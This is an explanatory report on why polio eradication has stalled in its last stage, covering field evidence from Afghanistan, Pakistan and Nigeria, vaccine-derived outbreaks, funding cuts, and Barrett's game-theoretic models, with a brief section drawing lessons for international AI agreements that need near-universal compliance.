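# Polio eradication's unfinished last stage and what it suggests about universal compliance with AI agreements

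## What the polio campaign set out to do

Polio is a viral disease that mainly affects children under five and can paralyse them for life. It has no cure, but vaccines prevent it. Since 1988 the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership of governments, international agencies and charities, has tried to eradicate it. The number of children paralysed by polio each year has since fallen by more than 99%. But wild poliovirus, the naturally occurring virus, still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and strains descended from one of the vaccines cause outbreaks elsewhere. The initiative has repeatedly missed its own deadlines for eradication.

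### A disease that mostly goes unseen

The virus spreads from person to person, mainly when traces of an infected person's faeces reach someone else's mouth on hands or in food or water. It multiplies in the throat and the intestine. Most people who catch it feel nothing or only slightly ill, and pass it on without knowing. *Poliomyelitis*, a fact page from the French research institute Institut Pasteur, reports that the virus attacks the motor neurons, the nerve cells that work the muscles, in 1 to 2% of infected people, and that one infection in 200 leads to irreversible paralysis. Between 5 and 10% of people with the paralytic form die because their breathing muscles fail. Before vaccination began in the 1950s, virtually every child caught the virus early in life, according to *Factsheet about poliomyelitis* from ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency.

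There are about 200 infections, on average, for each paralysed child, which makes it hard for the campaign to find the last of the virus. If every infection carries the same independent one-in-200 chance of paralysis, a chain of 200 infections has a 37% chance of paralysing nobody, and a chain of 500 has about a one-in-twelve chance. The virus can therefore spread through a district for a long time without paralysing anyone.

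Health workers look for the virus by testing stool samples from children who develop acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden limp weakness with several possible causes. They also test sewage, which contains virus from people who never fall ill. The two methods can give very different results in the same place. Karachi, Pakistan's largest city, had reported no wild polio cases in 2025 by the end of October, but its sewage kept testing positive, according to the Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2026). Most of the samples were genetically linked, so the commission, the expert panel that decides whether polio has gone, concluded that the virus was still spreading within the city.

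### Control, elimination and eradication

Governments can aim to control, eliminate or eradicate an infectious disease, in increasing order of ambition. Control means using public policy to hold the disease below the level it would reach if people protected only themselves. Being able to get vaccine for their own children lets parents reduce polio to some extent. If the state also pays for the vaccine and sends teams from door to door, polio will fall further, and that further reduction is what control achieves. Elimination means ending transmission in one country or region, while eradication means ending it everywhere, permanently.

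A country that has eliminated polio must keep vaccinating and testing for as long as the virus survives somewhere else. In 2022, for example, wild poliovirus from Pakistan turned up in Malawi and Mozambique, though Africa had reported no case of wild polio since 2016. The outbreak paralysed nine children. According to GPEI's *Polio eradication strategy 2022-2026* (2024), five countries vaccinated more than 50 million children in response and set up 15 new sites for testing wastewater, and the outbreak did not officially close until May 2024.

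The economic case for eradication is that it would make most of that spending unnecessary. The same strategy document estimates that eradication could save $33.1 billion in direct costs by 2100, compared with controlling the virus and responding to outbreaks indefinitely. That document is also an appeal to donors for another $2.4 billion, and the money would be saved only if the campaign finishes.

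People have eradicated two diseases, smallpox in humans and rinderpest in cattle and their relatives. Polio looked like a good candidate for a third because the virus has no animal host in which to survive between human outbreaks, laboratories can identify it, and a vaccine can interrupt its spread.

The campaign also does not need to immunise everyone, because of herd immunity. The virus survives in a population only by passing from infected people to susceptible ones. When enough people are immune, most infected people meet nobody they can infect, so each chain of infection ends and the virus never reaches the remaining unvaccinated children. The share of people who must be immune is high for polio, and higher where sanitation is poor. Even where the national average is high, the virus can keep spreading among unvaccinated children who live close together. Every newborn is susceptible,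 so a country that relaxes its vaccination effort soon loses its protection.

### Two vaccines

The campaign's main tool has been the oral vaccine, drops that contain live, weakened poliovirus. A dose costs about 15 to 20 US cents, and a volunteer with little training can give it. The vaccine builds immunity in the gut, where the virus multiplies, so it protects the child and makes the child less likely to infect others. The child excretes the weakened virus for a while, which can immunise people nearby who never had the drops. About 150 countries have relied on the oral vaccine, according to GPEI.

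The injected vaccine contains killed virus. It costs more to deliver because it needs needles and trained staff, and it immunises only the person who receives it. It prevents paralysis well but gives little protection in the gut, so a child who has had only the injection can still catch the virus, stay healthy and pass it on. The injection cannot stop an outbreak by itself. Richer countries that are free of polio mostly use it.

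The oral vaccine's great advantage also causes its main defect. Where too few people have had the drops, the weakened virus can pass between unvaccinated people for months and eventually regain the ability to paralyse. This vaccine-derived poliovirus behaves in the body just as the wild virus does. Since 2021 GPEI has used a genetically more stable version of the drops against outbreaks of type 2, one of the three types of poliovirus, and credits nearly two billion doses with a marked decline in new outbreaks. The campaign must use the oral vaccine to stop the wild virus, keep immunity high enough to prevent vaccine-derived viruses from spreading, and eventually withdraw the vaccine from every country.

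### The targets

In 1988 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the World Health Organization's (WHO) member states, resolved to eradicate polio worldwide. The disease was then paralysing about 350,000 children a year in 125 countries, according to a GPEI fact sheet (2025). About one infection in 200 causes paralysis, which implies some 70 million infections a year. The target date was 2000, the first deadline the campaign missed, according to a Reuters report in Arab News on a later postponement.

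Two of the three types of wild poliovirus have been eradicated. The last known case of type 2 was in 1999, and the certification commission declared that type eradicated in September 2015. The last known case of type 3 was in 2012, and it was certified eradicated in 2019. Type 1 remains in the wild, though it came close to disappearing in 2021, when Pakistan and Afghanistan together reported five cases.

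The initiative's strategy for 2022 to 2026 aimed to stop transmission of both wild and vaccine-derived poliovirus by the end of 2023. In September 2023 the Independent Monitoring Board, outside health experts who assess the campaign, warned that it would miss both goals. It did, according to the board's *The Glass Mountain* (2025). The initiative's leaders were slow to adjust. A month after the warning, their Polio Oversight Board agreed to keep aiming to end wild transmission in the 2024 low season, the months when the virus spreads least, with certification in 2026, according to GPEI's *POB Meeting* (2024). Instead, wild cases rose to 99 in 2024. The oversight board then moved its target for certifying the eradication of wild poliovirus to the end of 2027, and its target for certifying the elimination of type 2 vaccine-derived poliovirus to the end of 2029.

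Those are the current official targets, but in November 2025 the Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication judged it "highly unlikely" that transmission of the wild virus would stop by the end of 2026, as the first requires. Even if it did, the commission said, certification could not come before 2029. The wait is at least two years because polio can spread unnoticed, so each region has to show both that it found no wild virus and that its surveillance would have detected any. The campaign had already missed at least six self-imposed deadlines by August 2025, according to *The world nearly beat polio*, an Associated Press investigation published by PBS.

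### Who runs it and who pays

National governments lead the initiative together with WHO, the children's agency UNICEF, the service club Rotary International and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Gates Foundation and Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries, joined later. The partners and donor representatives sit on the Polio Oversight Board, whose power is limited to approving plans and budgets. Vaccination takes place country by country and depends on whoever governs the area. Hanan Balkhy, WHO's regional director for the Eastern Mediterranean, which includes Afghanistan and Pakistan, told the board in September 2025 that eradication would succeed only through strong national ownership and leadership, according to GPEI's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025).

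The campaign had cost $22 billion over 37 years by September 2025, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported, citing the monitoring board's findings. Most of the money since 1988 has come from two donors, the Gates Foundation (about 40%) and the United States (22.6%), according to Health Policy Watch's *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap* (2025). The oversight board's decision in 2024 to postpone the targets raised the cost of the strategy from $4.8 billion for 2022 to 2026 to $6.9 billion for 2022 to 2029, according to GPEI.

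The United States, the second-largest donor, began to pull back in 2025. It announced in January that it would leave WHO, and by July it had closed the operations of USAID, its development agency. According to the Independent Monitoring Board, the administration's budget proposal would also have ended the CDC's polio spending of nearly $200 million a year, although Congress proposed to keep polio funding unchanged. Balkhy had told WHO's executive board in February that the U.S. pullback meant the loss of $133 million a year for the initiative and another $100 million a year for WHO's own polio work.

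The oversight board set the initiative's 2026 budget at $786 million, which is $323 million, or 29%, less than in 2025. It tried to limit the cuts in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where wild virus remains. In a summary of its plan, GPEI (2025) put the reduction at 18% for those two countries, 26% for outbreak response, and, in other countries, 34% for surveillance and 32% for core functions. Even for the smallest of these cuts, it listed the risk as "stalled or even reversed progress toward wild polio eradication." The plan also ends support for surveillance in polio-free countries. Because the virus paralyses only one infected person in 200, a country that tests less may detect it later. Zakaria Sbitri of the European Commission, speaking for the donors, warned the board that cutting surveillance and outbreak response at the same time risked late detection and costlier containment.

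Funding recovered somewhat and then slipped again. In September 2025 the initiative still lacked $1.7 billion of the $6.9 billion it needed. At an event in Abu Dhabi that December, donors pledged $1.9 billion, of which about $1.2 billion was new, according to GPEI's *Meeting minutes of the Polio Oversight Board* (2025). Three months later the United Kingdom, which had given more than $1.75 billion to the campaign, announced that it would end its contributions. It had typically given between £50 million and £100 million a year, according to Global Health NOW's *UK cuts imperil polio eradication* (2026). The decision was part of a 40% reduction in British aid. In response, GPEI pointed out that poliovirus had been found in the UK earlier that year. The decision still stood in late October 2026, when Levin's *World Polio Day* (2026) reported doctors' warnings that it could weaken the whole effort.

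### The caution for AI

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would also need nearly every state and company to comply. One is an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it can be done safely. These proposals may stall as polio eradication has, with most of the work done and the goal unmet. How likely that is depends on why polio's last stage stalled and whether the same causes would affect the states and companies that build AI.

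## Why transmission continues: the field record

Wild polio almost disappeared from Pakistan and Afghanistan in 2021 but then came back. The table shows how many children it paralysed in each country.

| Year | Pakistan | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 147 | 29 |
| 2020 | 84 | 56 |
| 2021 | 1 | 4 |
| 2022 | 20 | 2 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 |
| 2024 | 74 | 25 |
| 2025 | 31 | 21 |
| 2026 | 12 (to 4 December) | 42 (to 23 October) |

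Afghanistan and Pakistan have together recorded more polio cases in 2026 than the 52 they recorded in 2025. Afghanistan had 42 cases by late October, already twice its 2025 total (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Pakistan's count has fallen by more than half, to 12. The twelfth case was a five-year-old in Bannu, a district in the north-west (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026*, 2026). Ten of the 12 cases come from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province on the Afghan border, and eight of those come from two districts (IANS, *Pakistan logs 12th polio case of 2026*, 2026).

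Mid-year counts tend to be misleadingly low because most cases appear in the second half of the year. Afghanistan had reported two cases by July 2025 and ended the year with 21. In July 2026 it had reported seven and Pakistan three. Hanan Balkhy, WHO's regional director, then spoke of a "historic opportunity" to stop the virus in Pakistan and called the next six to 12 months critical (Ahmed, 2026, *WHO sees ‘historic opportunity’ to end polio in Pakistan*). Three months later Afghanistan's count was six times its July figure. Totals can also grow after the year ends. The present figure for 2025 is 11 higher than the 41 cases WHO's director-general gave in February 2026 (Global Polio Eradication Initiative, 2026, *Vaccines are bringing us closer to the eradication of polio*).

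The campaign may deserve little credit for the low case counts of 2021 to 2023. Polio researchers Natalia Molodecky and Roland Sutter analysed its data and gave their findings to the Independent Monitoring Board. During those years, immunity to type 1 fell below 90% in both Pakistan and Afghanistan, partly because Covid restrictions had cut back vaccination campaigns, and immunity to type 2 fell below 80%. Yet wild type 1 and vaccine-derived type 2 both nearly vanished. The board thinks the most likely explanation is that lockdowns stopped people from carrying the virus between cities such as Karachi, Peshawar and Kandahar. Type 1 immunity had peaked in 2019, which helped, but Pakistan had 147 cases that year, so immunity at that level did not stop the virus while people travelled freely. The argument rests largely on timing, but it does explain why type 2 also stopped even though fewer children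 were immune to it.

### Access and conflict

The Taliban, who have governed Afghanistan since 2021, allow polio vaccination, but in the south they do not let teams go from house to house, so parents have to bring their children to a vaccination site. The director of Afghanistan's polio operations centre told the Independent Monitoring Board in 2025 that the government would not permit house-to-house visits there, and that sending female vaccinators would have "negative consequences". Teams that cannot enter homes do not know how many children are inside, so they cannot list the ones they missed and return for them. The board estimated that campaigns in the south reach 70 to 80% of children at most. Partner agencies also described arrests of vaccination teams. The board wrote that "there is currently no viable plan for zero transmission in south Afghanistan."

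In the east of the country, under the same national government, the campaign has worked much better. Local officials and elders support it, and each team covers a small cluster of houses and keeps a logbook of missed children. When the board reported in September 2025, the corridor between Peshawar and eastern Afghanistan had gone without a paralytic case since February 2024. This contrast is good evidence that the rules on access matter, though the two regions differ in other ways.

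The virus soon returned to the east despite good access. In August 2026 health officials there confirmed six new cases within a month. Aminullah Sharif, head of public health in Nangarhar province, attributed the rise mainly to the mass return of Afghan refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *6 new polio cases confirmed in E. Afghanistan amid returnee influx* (2026). National officials give the same explanation for the nationwide rise.

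Families returning from Pakistan could plausibly be bringing the virus into Afghanistan, as it has always moved with people between the two countries. In 2024, 22% of Pakistan's cases and 32% of Afghanistan's were in border districts. But migration cannot be the whole cause. Six of seven cases that Afghanistan confirmed in September 2026 were in Kandahar and Helmand, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan records 7 new polio cases, raising 2026 total to 32* (2026). Both are southern provinces, where vaccination teams cannot go door to door. Returning families may bring the virus to any province, but it spreads only where enough children are unvaccinated. Afghan officials also have an interest in an explanation that places the source in Pakistan.

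In Pakistan, militants keep vaccinators out. The Pakistani Taliban, which is separate from the Afghan Taliban and at war with the Pakistani state, has claimed many of the attacks on the campaign. Attackers have killed at least 70 polio workers since 2012, as well as police officers guarding them. In 2012 militant commanders in Waziristan, on the Afghan border, banned vaccination and demanded an end to American drone strikes. Two years later Pakistan had 306 polio cases, the most since 2000. The army then took control of much of the area, vaccinators went in, and by 2015 new cases had fallen by 70%. Cases rose when vaccinators lost access and fell when they regained it, so the link is less likely to be a coincidence.

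Only about 1.2 million of the 45.4 million children whom Pakistan's polio campaign tries to reach now live where insecurity limits its work. Most of them are in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, where teams had missed more than 100,000 children entirely by mid-2025. Even a cluster this small can keep the virus circulating, because teams miss the same children round after round. Bannu, one of the places where insecurity has kept teams from reaching children, has had four of this year's cases.

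Pakistan's military leaders told the board that heavy security often makes campaigns less effective. In parts of southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, respected local people have accompanied the teams instead, with fewer visible soldiers, and this scheme reached 83% of the children earlier campaigns had missed. The two governments also coordinate despite poor relations, and their next campaigns are due to run simultaneously from 12 to 18 December, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026).

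### Distrust and the CIA's vaccination ruse

In 2011 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was trying to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, in northern Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in the town as a cover for collecting DNA from bin Laden's children. The story became public that July and gave the Pakistani Taliban, which had long portrayed vaccination as a foreign plot, a real example to cite.

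Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann measured the effect on childhood vaccination in *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022). They compared children due for their vaccines before the news broke with children due afterwards, across districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. Vaccination fell furthest where those parties were popular, as would be expected if the news and the Taliban's use of it put parents off. For each standard deviation of extra support (roughly the typical gap between a district and the average), vaccination rates fell by 12 to 20%.

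That is a large effect, and the design is stronger than a before-and-after comparison because anything that changed equally across the country cancels out. For the same reason, it measures only the difference between districts, not the total national effect. It also cannot separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda that exploited it. If militants obstructed vaccinators more in the same districts after 2011, some of the fall would be due to reduced access.

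Pakistan's polio cases fell from 198 in 2011 to 58 in 2012, then rose to 93 in 2013 and peaked at 306 in 2014, after the ban in Waziristan. People sometimes blame the ruse for the overall rise. It probably made the ban and the killings easier to justify, but the case counts alone cannot show how much polio it caused.

Parents have other reasons for refusing, including rumours that the drops cause infertility or contain pork fat. In April 2019, more than 25,000 children were taken to hospital after a false report that the vaccine made children faint. Open refusal is still rare. Pakistan's April 2025 campaign recorded about 61,000 refusals among some 45 million children, or roughly one in 700. Around 37,000 of those refusals were in Karachi. The true number is probably higher, since a parent who does not want to argue can hide a child or ask the vaccinator to record a dose the child never had.

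### Management and false records

After giving the drops, a vaccinator marks the child's finger with ink, and supervisors later look for the mark. A vaccinator can easily cheat by inking the finger without giving the drops. When polio returned to Pakistan in 2022, officials suspected that some health workers had done this to help parents avoid having their children vaccinated.

Nigeria now has the largest outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio, and its polio team told the Independent Monitoring Board that vaccinators had put ink marks on 13% of children without vaccinating them. The reasons included poor training and fear of reporting low coverage. Local politicians had also given vaccination jobs to friends and relatives. In the same period, about 90% of areas passed Nigeria's sample surveys of campaign quality. A survey that relies on ink marks would count the falsely marked children as vaccinated,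 so a good score may be a poor measure of how many children are immune.

In Pakistan, poor campaign work accounts for more than half of missed children, according to the board. Teams visit a house and leave without vaccinating every child because they are poorly trained, poorly supervised, or worn out. The board also compared the coverage of successive local campaigns over ten years. In 44% of cases, the later campaign reached a smaller share of children than the one before it, and over the last five years the figure was 48%. If coverage changed at random, it would be about half. Some of these changes must be trivial, especially where coverage is already high, but a programme that learned from each round should do better. In Punjab, which is more peaceful than the border provinces, coverage fell in 50% of cases.

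Computer modelling supports the same conclusion. In *Review of Poliovirus Transmission and Economic Modeling to Support Global Polio Eradication*, Thompson and Badizadegan (2024) recount that their group judged the eradication effort off track in January 2020, before the pandemic, and attributed this mainly to the low quality of vaccination campaigns.

The *Dawn* editorial *Polio mountain* (2025) argues that management does not improve because funding rewards effort instead of results and accountability systems produce reports instead of penalties. The monitoring board similarly found that funding for Afghanistan continued however badly the authorities ran the programme. It proposed moving responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan from WHO's headquarters in Geneva to its Eastern Mediterranean office, partly to weaken the impression that eradication is a Western project. Pakistan's leaders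 do appear committed. The board praised their candour in 2025, and a minister of state led the Pakistani delegation when it met again in July 2026. According to State of Children's *Insecurity Hampers Polio Campaign, Watchdog Told* (2026), the delegation reported only three cases for the year so far, and nine more have followed.

### Outbreaks that the vaccine started

Vaccine-derived viruses now paralyse more children than the wild virus does. In 2024, type 2 strains alone caused more than 400 cases, compared with 99 from wild polio.

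Vaccine-derived polio strains develop while the weakened virus from the oral vaccine passes between unvaccinated children. The virus mutates as it multiplies, and a few mutations can undo the changes that made it harmless. Viruses with those mutations also spread more easily, so they displace the weakened ones. Type 2 poliovirus regains its strength most readily.

By 2015 wild type 2 was gone, and the type 2 part of the drops seemed to carry a risk without a benefit. So in April 2016 every country using the three-type drops switched to a version that protects against types 1 and 3 only. The plan depended on type 2 vaccine virus dying out before immunity to it faded, but the virus survived. Children born after the switch had no gut immunity to type 2, so the surviving strains spread among them. To stop these outbreaks, health workers had to bring back type 2 drops, which started new outbreaks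 in places with poor coverage.

Thompson and Badizadegan call the withdrawal a failure. Before 2016 their group had assumed in its models that countries would manage the risks well, but countries then fell short of that. A later evaluation, commissioned by the campaign, reached the same verdict in 2024, counting more than 3,300 children paralysed and over $1.8 billion spent on responding to outbreaks.

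Thompson and Badizadegan's group estimated that if countries held back the older type 2 drops until the newer, more stable vaccine arrived, they would probably allow more than a thousand extra cases of paralysis. The group also calculated that even an ideal new vaccine would probably not end every type 2 outbreak. A better vaccine reduces the danger of leaving children unvaccinated but doesn't remove it, and new strains have continued to appear where immunity is low.

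By mid-August 2025, the number of vaccine-derived cases worldwide was 23% below the same period of 2024. *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (Paul, 2026) reports that detections of the virus in WHO's African region fell by a third in 2026, with 183 cases recorded. Five countries in the region had stopped their outbreaks by August, according to *Five African countries end polio outbreaks* (WHO Regional Office for Africa, 2026). Some of the fall may reflect weaker detection, since the campaign cut its surveillance budget in the same year. The monitoring board had already warned that gaps in testing might be hiding infections in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

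Part of the remaining burden results from a deliberate choice. In 2022 the African programme lacked the money, vaccine and staff to fight every outbreak at once. It put wild polio first, then type 1 vaccine-derived strains, and accepted that type 2 would paralyse more children in the meantime. This brought results in Madagascar, which by mid-2025 had gone five quarters without detecting its type 1 strain. But Nigeria had 36% of the world's type 2 cases in 2024, and a strain that emerged in its Zamfara state has reached 26 countries.

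### What India and Nigeria overcame

India had 741 wild polio cases in 2009, more than any other country, and many experts expected it to be the last to eliminate the disease. In Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, two poor and crowded northern states, the virus spread easily and the oral vaccine worked poorly, so a child might need ten doses or more. The government ran frequent vaccination campaigns and adopted vaccines that gave better protection per dose against the types of poliovirus still circulating. Its teams tracked newborns and vaccinated travelling families at railway stations, and Muslim clerics helped answer rumours. India's last wild case was in January 2011.

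Nigeria faced organised refusal. In 2003 political and religious leaders in Kano and some other northern states suspended polio vaccination, saying the drops contained substances that would sterilise girls or infect them with HIV. Many people there already distrusted Western medicine because Pfizer had tested an antibiotic on children in Kano during a meningitis epidemic in 1996. Kano's boycott lasted about 11 months, and virus from northern Nigeria spread to about 20 countries that had been free of polio or nearly so. The boycott ended in 2004, after talks and further testing, when the state accepted vaccine made in Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country. It was the same type of vaccine, but Kano's leaders could accept it from this supplier without appearing to give in.

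Wild polio survived in Nigeria for another 12 years, in its last years in the north-eastern state of Borno, where the Islamist group Boko Haram kept vaccinators out of many villages. The last cases were in 2016. Nobody could search the whole area, so modellers had to estimate the probability that the virus was still spreading undetected. Thompson and Badizadegan report that the regional certification commission used their group's estimates when it declared Africa free of wild polio in 2020.

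India eliminated the wild virus despite crowding, poor sanitation and a vaccine that worked badly, and Nigeria did so despite a boycott and an insurgency, so none of these obstacles makes success impossible. But neither country's national government banned house-to-house visits across a whole region, as Afghanistan's does. And Nigeria's current outbreaks show that a country can eliminate the wild virus and still vaccinate too few children to prevent vaccine-derived strains.

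It is much harder to tell from such histories which cause matters most. India changed its vaccines, the number of campaigns and its tracking of children within a few years, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Comparisons within one country are more informative because more stays the same. Researchers can compare Waziristan before and after the army moved in, for example, or Pakistani districts before and after the CIA's ruse became public. These comparisons are most useful for studying access and trust. Management is harder to study this way because the vaccination records researchers would need are least reliable where management is worst.

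## What game theory says about the last country

Field evidence can show why vaccinators missed particular children, but not whether a country that could eliminate polio would choose to. That choice depends on what elimination would cost the country, what the country would gain, and what it expects other countries to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such interdependent decisions. In *Global Disease Eradication* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett used it to ask when the last country with a disease would choose to eliminate it.

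### The lowest share decides

Barrett's model starts from R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune, one case infects (1 − p) × R0 others. The disease dies out when that figure falls below one, so the immune share must exceed 1 − 1/R0. Barrett takes R0 to be about 6 for polio, which gives a threshold of 83%. For measles, R0 can be more than twice as high, which puts the threshold above 91%.

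Eradication requires every country to reach the threshold, so the lowest national share decides the outcome. Suppose ten countries have equal populations, and nine have immunised 95% of their people while the tenth has immunised 80%. The average is 93.5%, well above the threshold, but each case in the tenth country still infects 1.2 others (0.2 × 6), so the virus keeps spreading there. If the other nine immunised everybody, the average would rise to 98% and the tenth country would still have polio. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, a joint task whose result depends on the participant who does least.

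The 83% threshold is only a rough guide, because Barrett assumes that the vaccine always works, that R0 is the same everywhere, and that people within a country mix evenly. If poor sanitation raised R0 to 10, the threshold would be 90%.

Barrett proves that if people vaccinate only for their own benefit and vaccination has any downside for them, too few will do it to eliminate the disease. As immunity approaches the threshold for elimination, an unvaccinated child's risk of infection falls towards zero, so even a small expense, loss of time or risk of side effects becomes a reason to skip the vaccine. Governments therefore have to step in, but a government can face a similar temptation when its neighbours have eliminated the disease.

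### Whether finishing pays

Barrett, in *Eradication versus control* (2004), describes four possible situations, depending on the costs and benefits:

- Eradication costs the world more than it is worth, so countries control the disease and leave it there.
- Elimination is worth so much that every country does it regardless of the others.
- No country gains by eliminating the disease alone, but each gains by doing so once all the others have. This is a coordination game.
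- The world as a whole would gain from eradication, but the last country would not gain from eliminating the disease even after all the others had. Barrett calls this a prisoner's dilemma.

An invented example shows how a coordination game can turn into a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries still have polio, and each can eliminate it or only control it. If both eliminate it, the disease is gone, both can stop vaccinating, and each gains 10. A country that eliminates it alone has fewer cases but must keep vaccinating against imported virus, so it gains only 3. A country that only controls polio gains 3 if its neighbour eliminates it, because less virus crosses the border. The table gives one country's result after subtracting the cost of elimination.

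| The country's choice | Neighbour eliminates | Neighbour only controls |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate, at a cost of 5 | 5 | −2 |
| Eliminate, at a cost of 8 | 2 | −5 |
| Only control | 3 | 0 |

If elimination costs 5, each country will do it once it is sure that the other will, since it then nets 5 instead of the 3 it would get by only controlling the disease. If elimination costs 8, each does better by only controlling the disease, whatever the other does. Both then end up with 0, although they would have had 2 each if both had eliminated it.

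In this example, the neighbour's success removes the country's motive to eliminate the disease. If the country gained nothing from fewer infections crossing the border, it would compare 2 with 0 and eliminate the disease even at a cost of 8. In Barrett's model too, as other countries eliminate a disease, the last one imports less of it and has less to gain from eliminating its own. But their success also makes elimination more worthwhile for the last country, because elimination will last only if the virus has nowhere to return from. Which effect is stronger depends on the costs.

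In Barrett's model, the last country pays for elimination once but pays for control and the remaining cases every year. If it discounts future costs at 3% a year, a permanent yearly cost is worth about 33 times that amount today. The country would therefore refuse to eliminate the disease only if elimination cost more than about 33 times the yearly cost of living with it, which suggests that the prisoner's dilemma should be fairly rare. But the model assumes that every child costs the same to vaccinate. The last children may live behind a front line, and reaching them can cost far more. A government that expects to be out of office in five years may also care little about savings 30 years from now.

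### Payment and enforcement

In a coordination game, countries need only a credible assurance that the others will act, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs. In the example, any payment above 1 makes elimination the better choice for a country facing a cost of 8. If its neighbour has already eliminated polio, the neighbour's payoff rises by 7 (from −5 to 2) when the country follows, so the neighbour can afford to pay. But the payment has to depend on elimination, or the country can take the money and continue as before.

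Smallpox shows how much rich countries can gain by paying for eradication. Barrett estimates that eradicating it was worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world, while international funding for the campaign totaled about $100 million. He calculates a benefit-cost ratio of about 450 to 1, which is too high because it counts only what rich countries paid, by his own account about a third of the cost of eliminating smallpox from developing countries. Including the rest lowers the ratio to about 150 to 1, and his 2003 paper put it at about 90 to 1. The United States alone saved about $150 million a year by no longer vaccinating, so it would have profited even if it had paid the whole international bill.

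Yet donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the first seven years of the smallpox campaign. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) suggests that the United States held back partly because it hoped others would contribute and thought they should. The benefits were also spread so widely within each country that nobody lobbied hard for them. Barrett concludes that success was not inevitable, even though in theory free riding (leaving others to pay) should not have been a problem.

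Barrett expected rich countries' self-interest to support polio eradication too. He cited an estimate that the United States would save about $230 million a year if vaccination ended, a present value of about $7.7 billion at a 3% discount rate. Yet the United States began to withdraw its support in 2025, and Britain followed in 2026. This looks like free riding, and donors may be more prone to it than the countries that still have the virus. But both governments were cutting foreign aid in general, so they may never have weighed the costs and benefits of eradicating polio.

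The alternative to payment is punishment, which WHO has no power to impose. Its constitution lets it adopt regulations against the international spread of disease but not penalise states that ignore them, and by 2004 it had adopted such regulations only twice. It relied mainly on recommendations and, for polio, on publicly naming countries that fell behind. Public criticism can embarrass a government that values its standing abroad, but it is unlikely to influence one as isolated as the Taliban's.

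### Stopping the vaccine together

The savings that would justify paying for eradication come only if countries stop vaccinating, which is another collective action problem. Barrett's *Stop! The Polio Vaccination Cessation Game* examines whether each country would, after eradication, keep using the oral vaccine, switch to the injected one, or stop vaccinating. Any country that keeps using the oral vaccine can export vaccine-derived virus, which is most dangerous to countries that have stopped vaccinating. A government that doubts that its neighbours will give up the oral vaccine therefore has a reason to keep vaccinating.

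Trust between governments is not enough to make stopping the oral polio vaccine safe. Countries withdrew the type 2 oral vaccine together in 2016, and outbreaks still followed. In *An economic analysis of poliovirus risk management policy options for 2013–2052*, Duintjer Tebbens, Pallansch and colleagues (2015) had simulated a complete end to the oral vaccine and found a high probability of at least one outbreak afterwards. They also found that continuing to use it would mean high costs, many cases, or both.

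Estimates of the net benefits of polio eradication have fallen. According to *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling*, analysts in the mid-2000s expected net benefits of $40–50 billion over 2010–2029, while a 2015 analysis put them at about $16 billion over 2013–2052. The estimates use different price years, but the later one is much lower even though it covers twice as many years. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Sustaining a Polio-free World*, a strategy presented to the World Health Assembly in May 2026, also calls for continued spending on detection and response long after the last case. A smaller eventual saving gives donors less reason to pay for the last stage.

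### Eradicate, or settle for control?

Some supporters of eradication concluded long ago that the campaign should change its goal. Arita, Nakane and Fenner (2006) argued in *Is polio eradication realistic?* that polio may be much harder to eradicate than smallpox and that the world should aim to control it instead. Isao Arita and Frank Fenner were both veterans of the smallpox campaign. According to *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative*, the critics objected that poor countries had to put huge effort into using the donors' resources, which harmed their other health work. The critics proposed merging parts of the polio programme into general immunisation once there were 500 cases a year or fewer. Wild polio cases fell below that mark years ago, but the total including vaccine-derived cases was still near 500 in 2024.

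At a meeting in early 2007, WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, and a group of polio experts considered whether to continue the eradication effort. Most wanted to, "even though many had doubts", according to an Associated Press report quoted in the Center for Global Development's *Fighting Paralysis in the Polio Program* (2007).

Two economic analyses published in 2007 supported eradication. Barrett and Hoel (2007), in *Optimal Disease Eradication*, showed that if eradication is feasible, the best policy is either to eradicate the disease or to vaccinate at a low rate, never to vaccinate at a high rate indefinitely. A country that vaccinates just below the rate needed for elimination pays nearly the full cost of elimination every year, while a little more effort would let it stop paying altogether.

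In *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis* (2007), Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens compared eradication with two forms of control over 20 years. They estimated that relying on routine immunisation alone would cost more than $3.5 billion and leave about 200,000 children paralysed every year in low-income countries. Holding cases to about 1,500 a year would cost around $10 billion. Eradication would lead to fewer cases and lower total costs than control, even if achieving it took several billion dollars more. In their model, small reductions in vaccination could cause large outbreaks, and "wavering commitment" would lead to more cases, higher costs and no eradication.

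Both analyses assume that polio can be eradicated, which the critics doubted. India soon provided a test. The *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019* recounts that Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens's model suggested sufficiently intensive vaccination could stop the virus there. India succeeded in 2011, which proved the modellers right.

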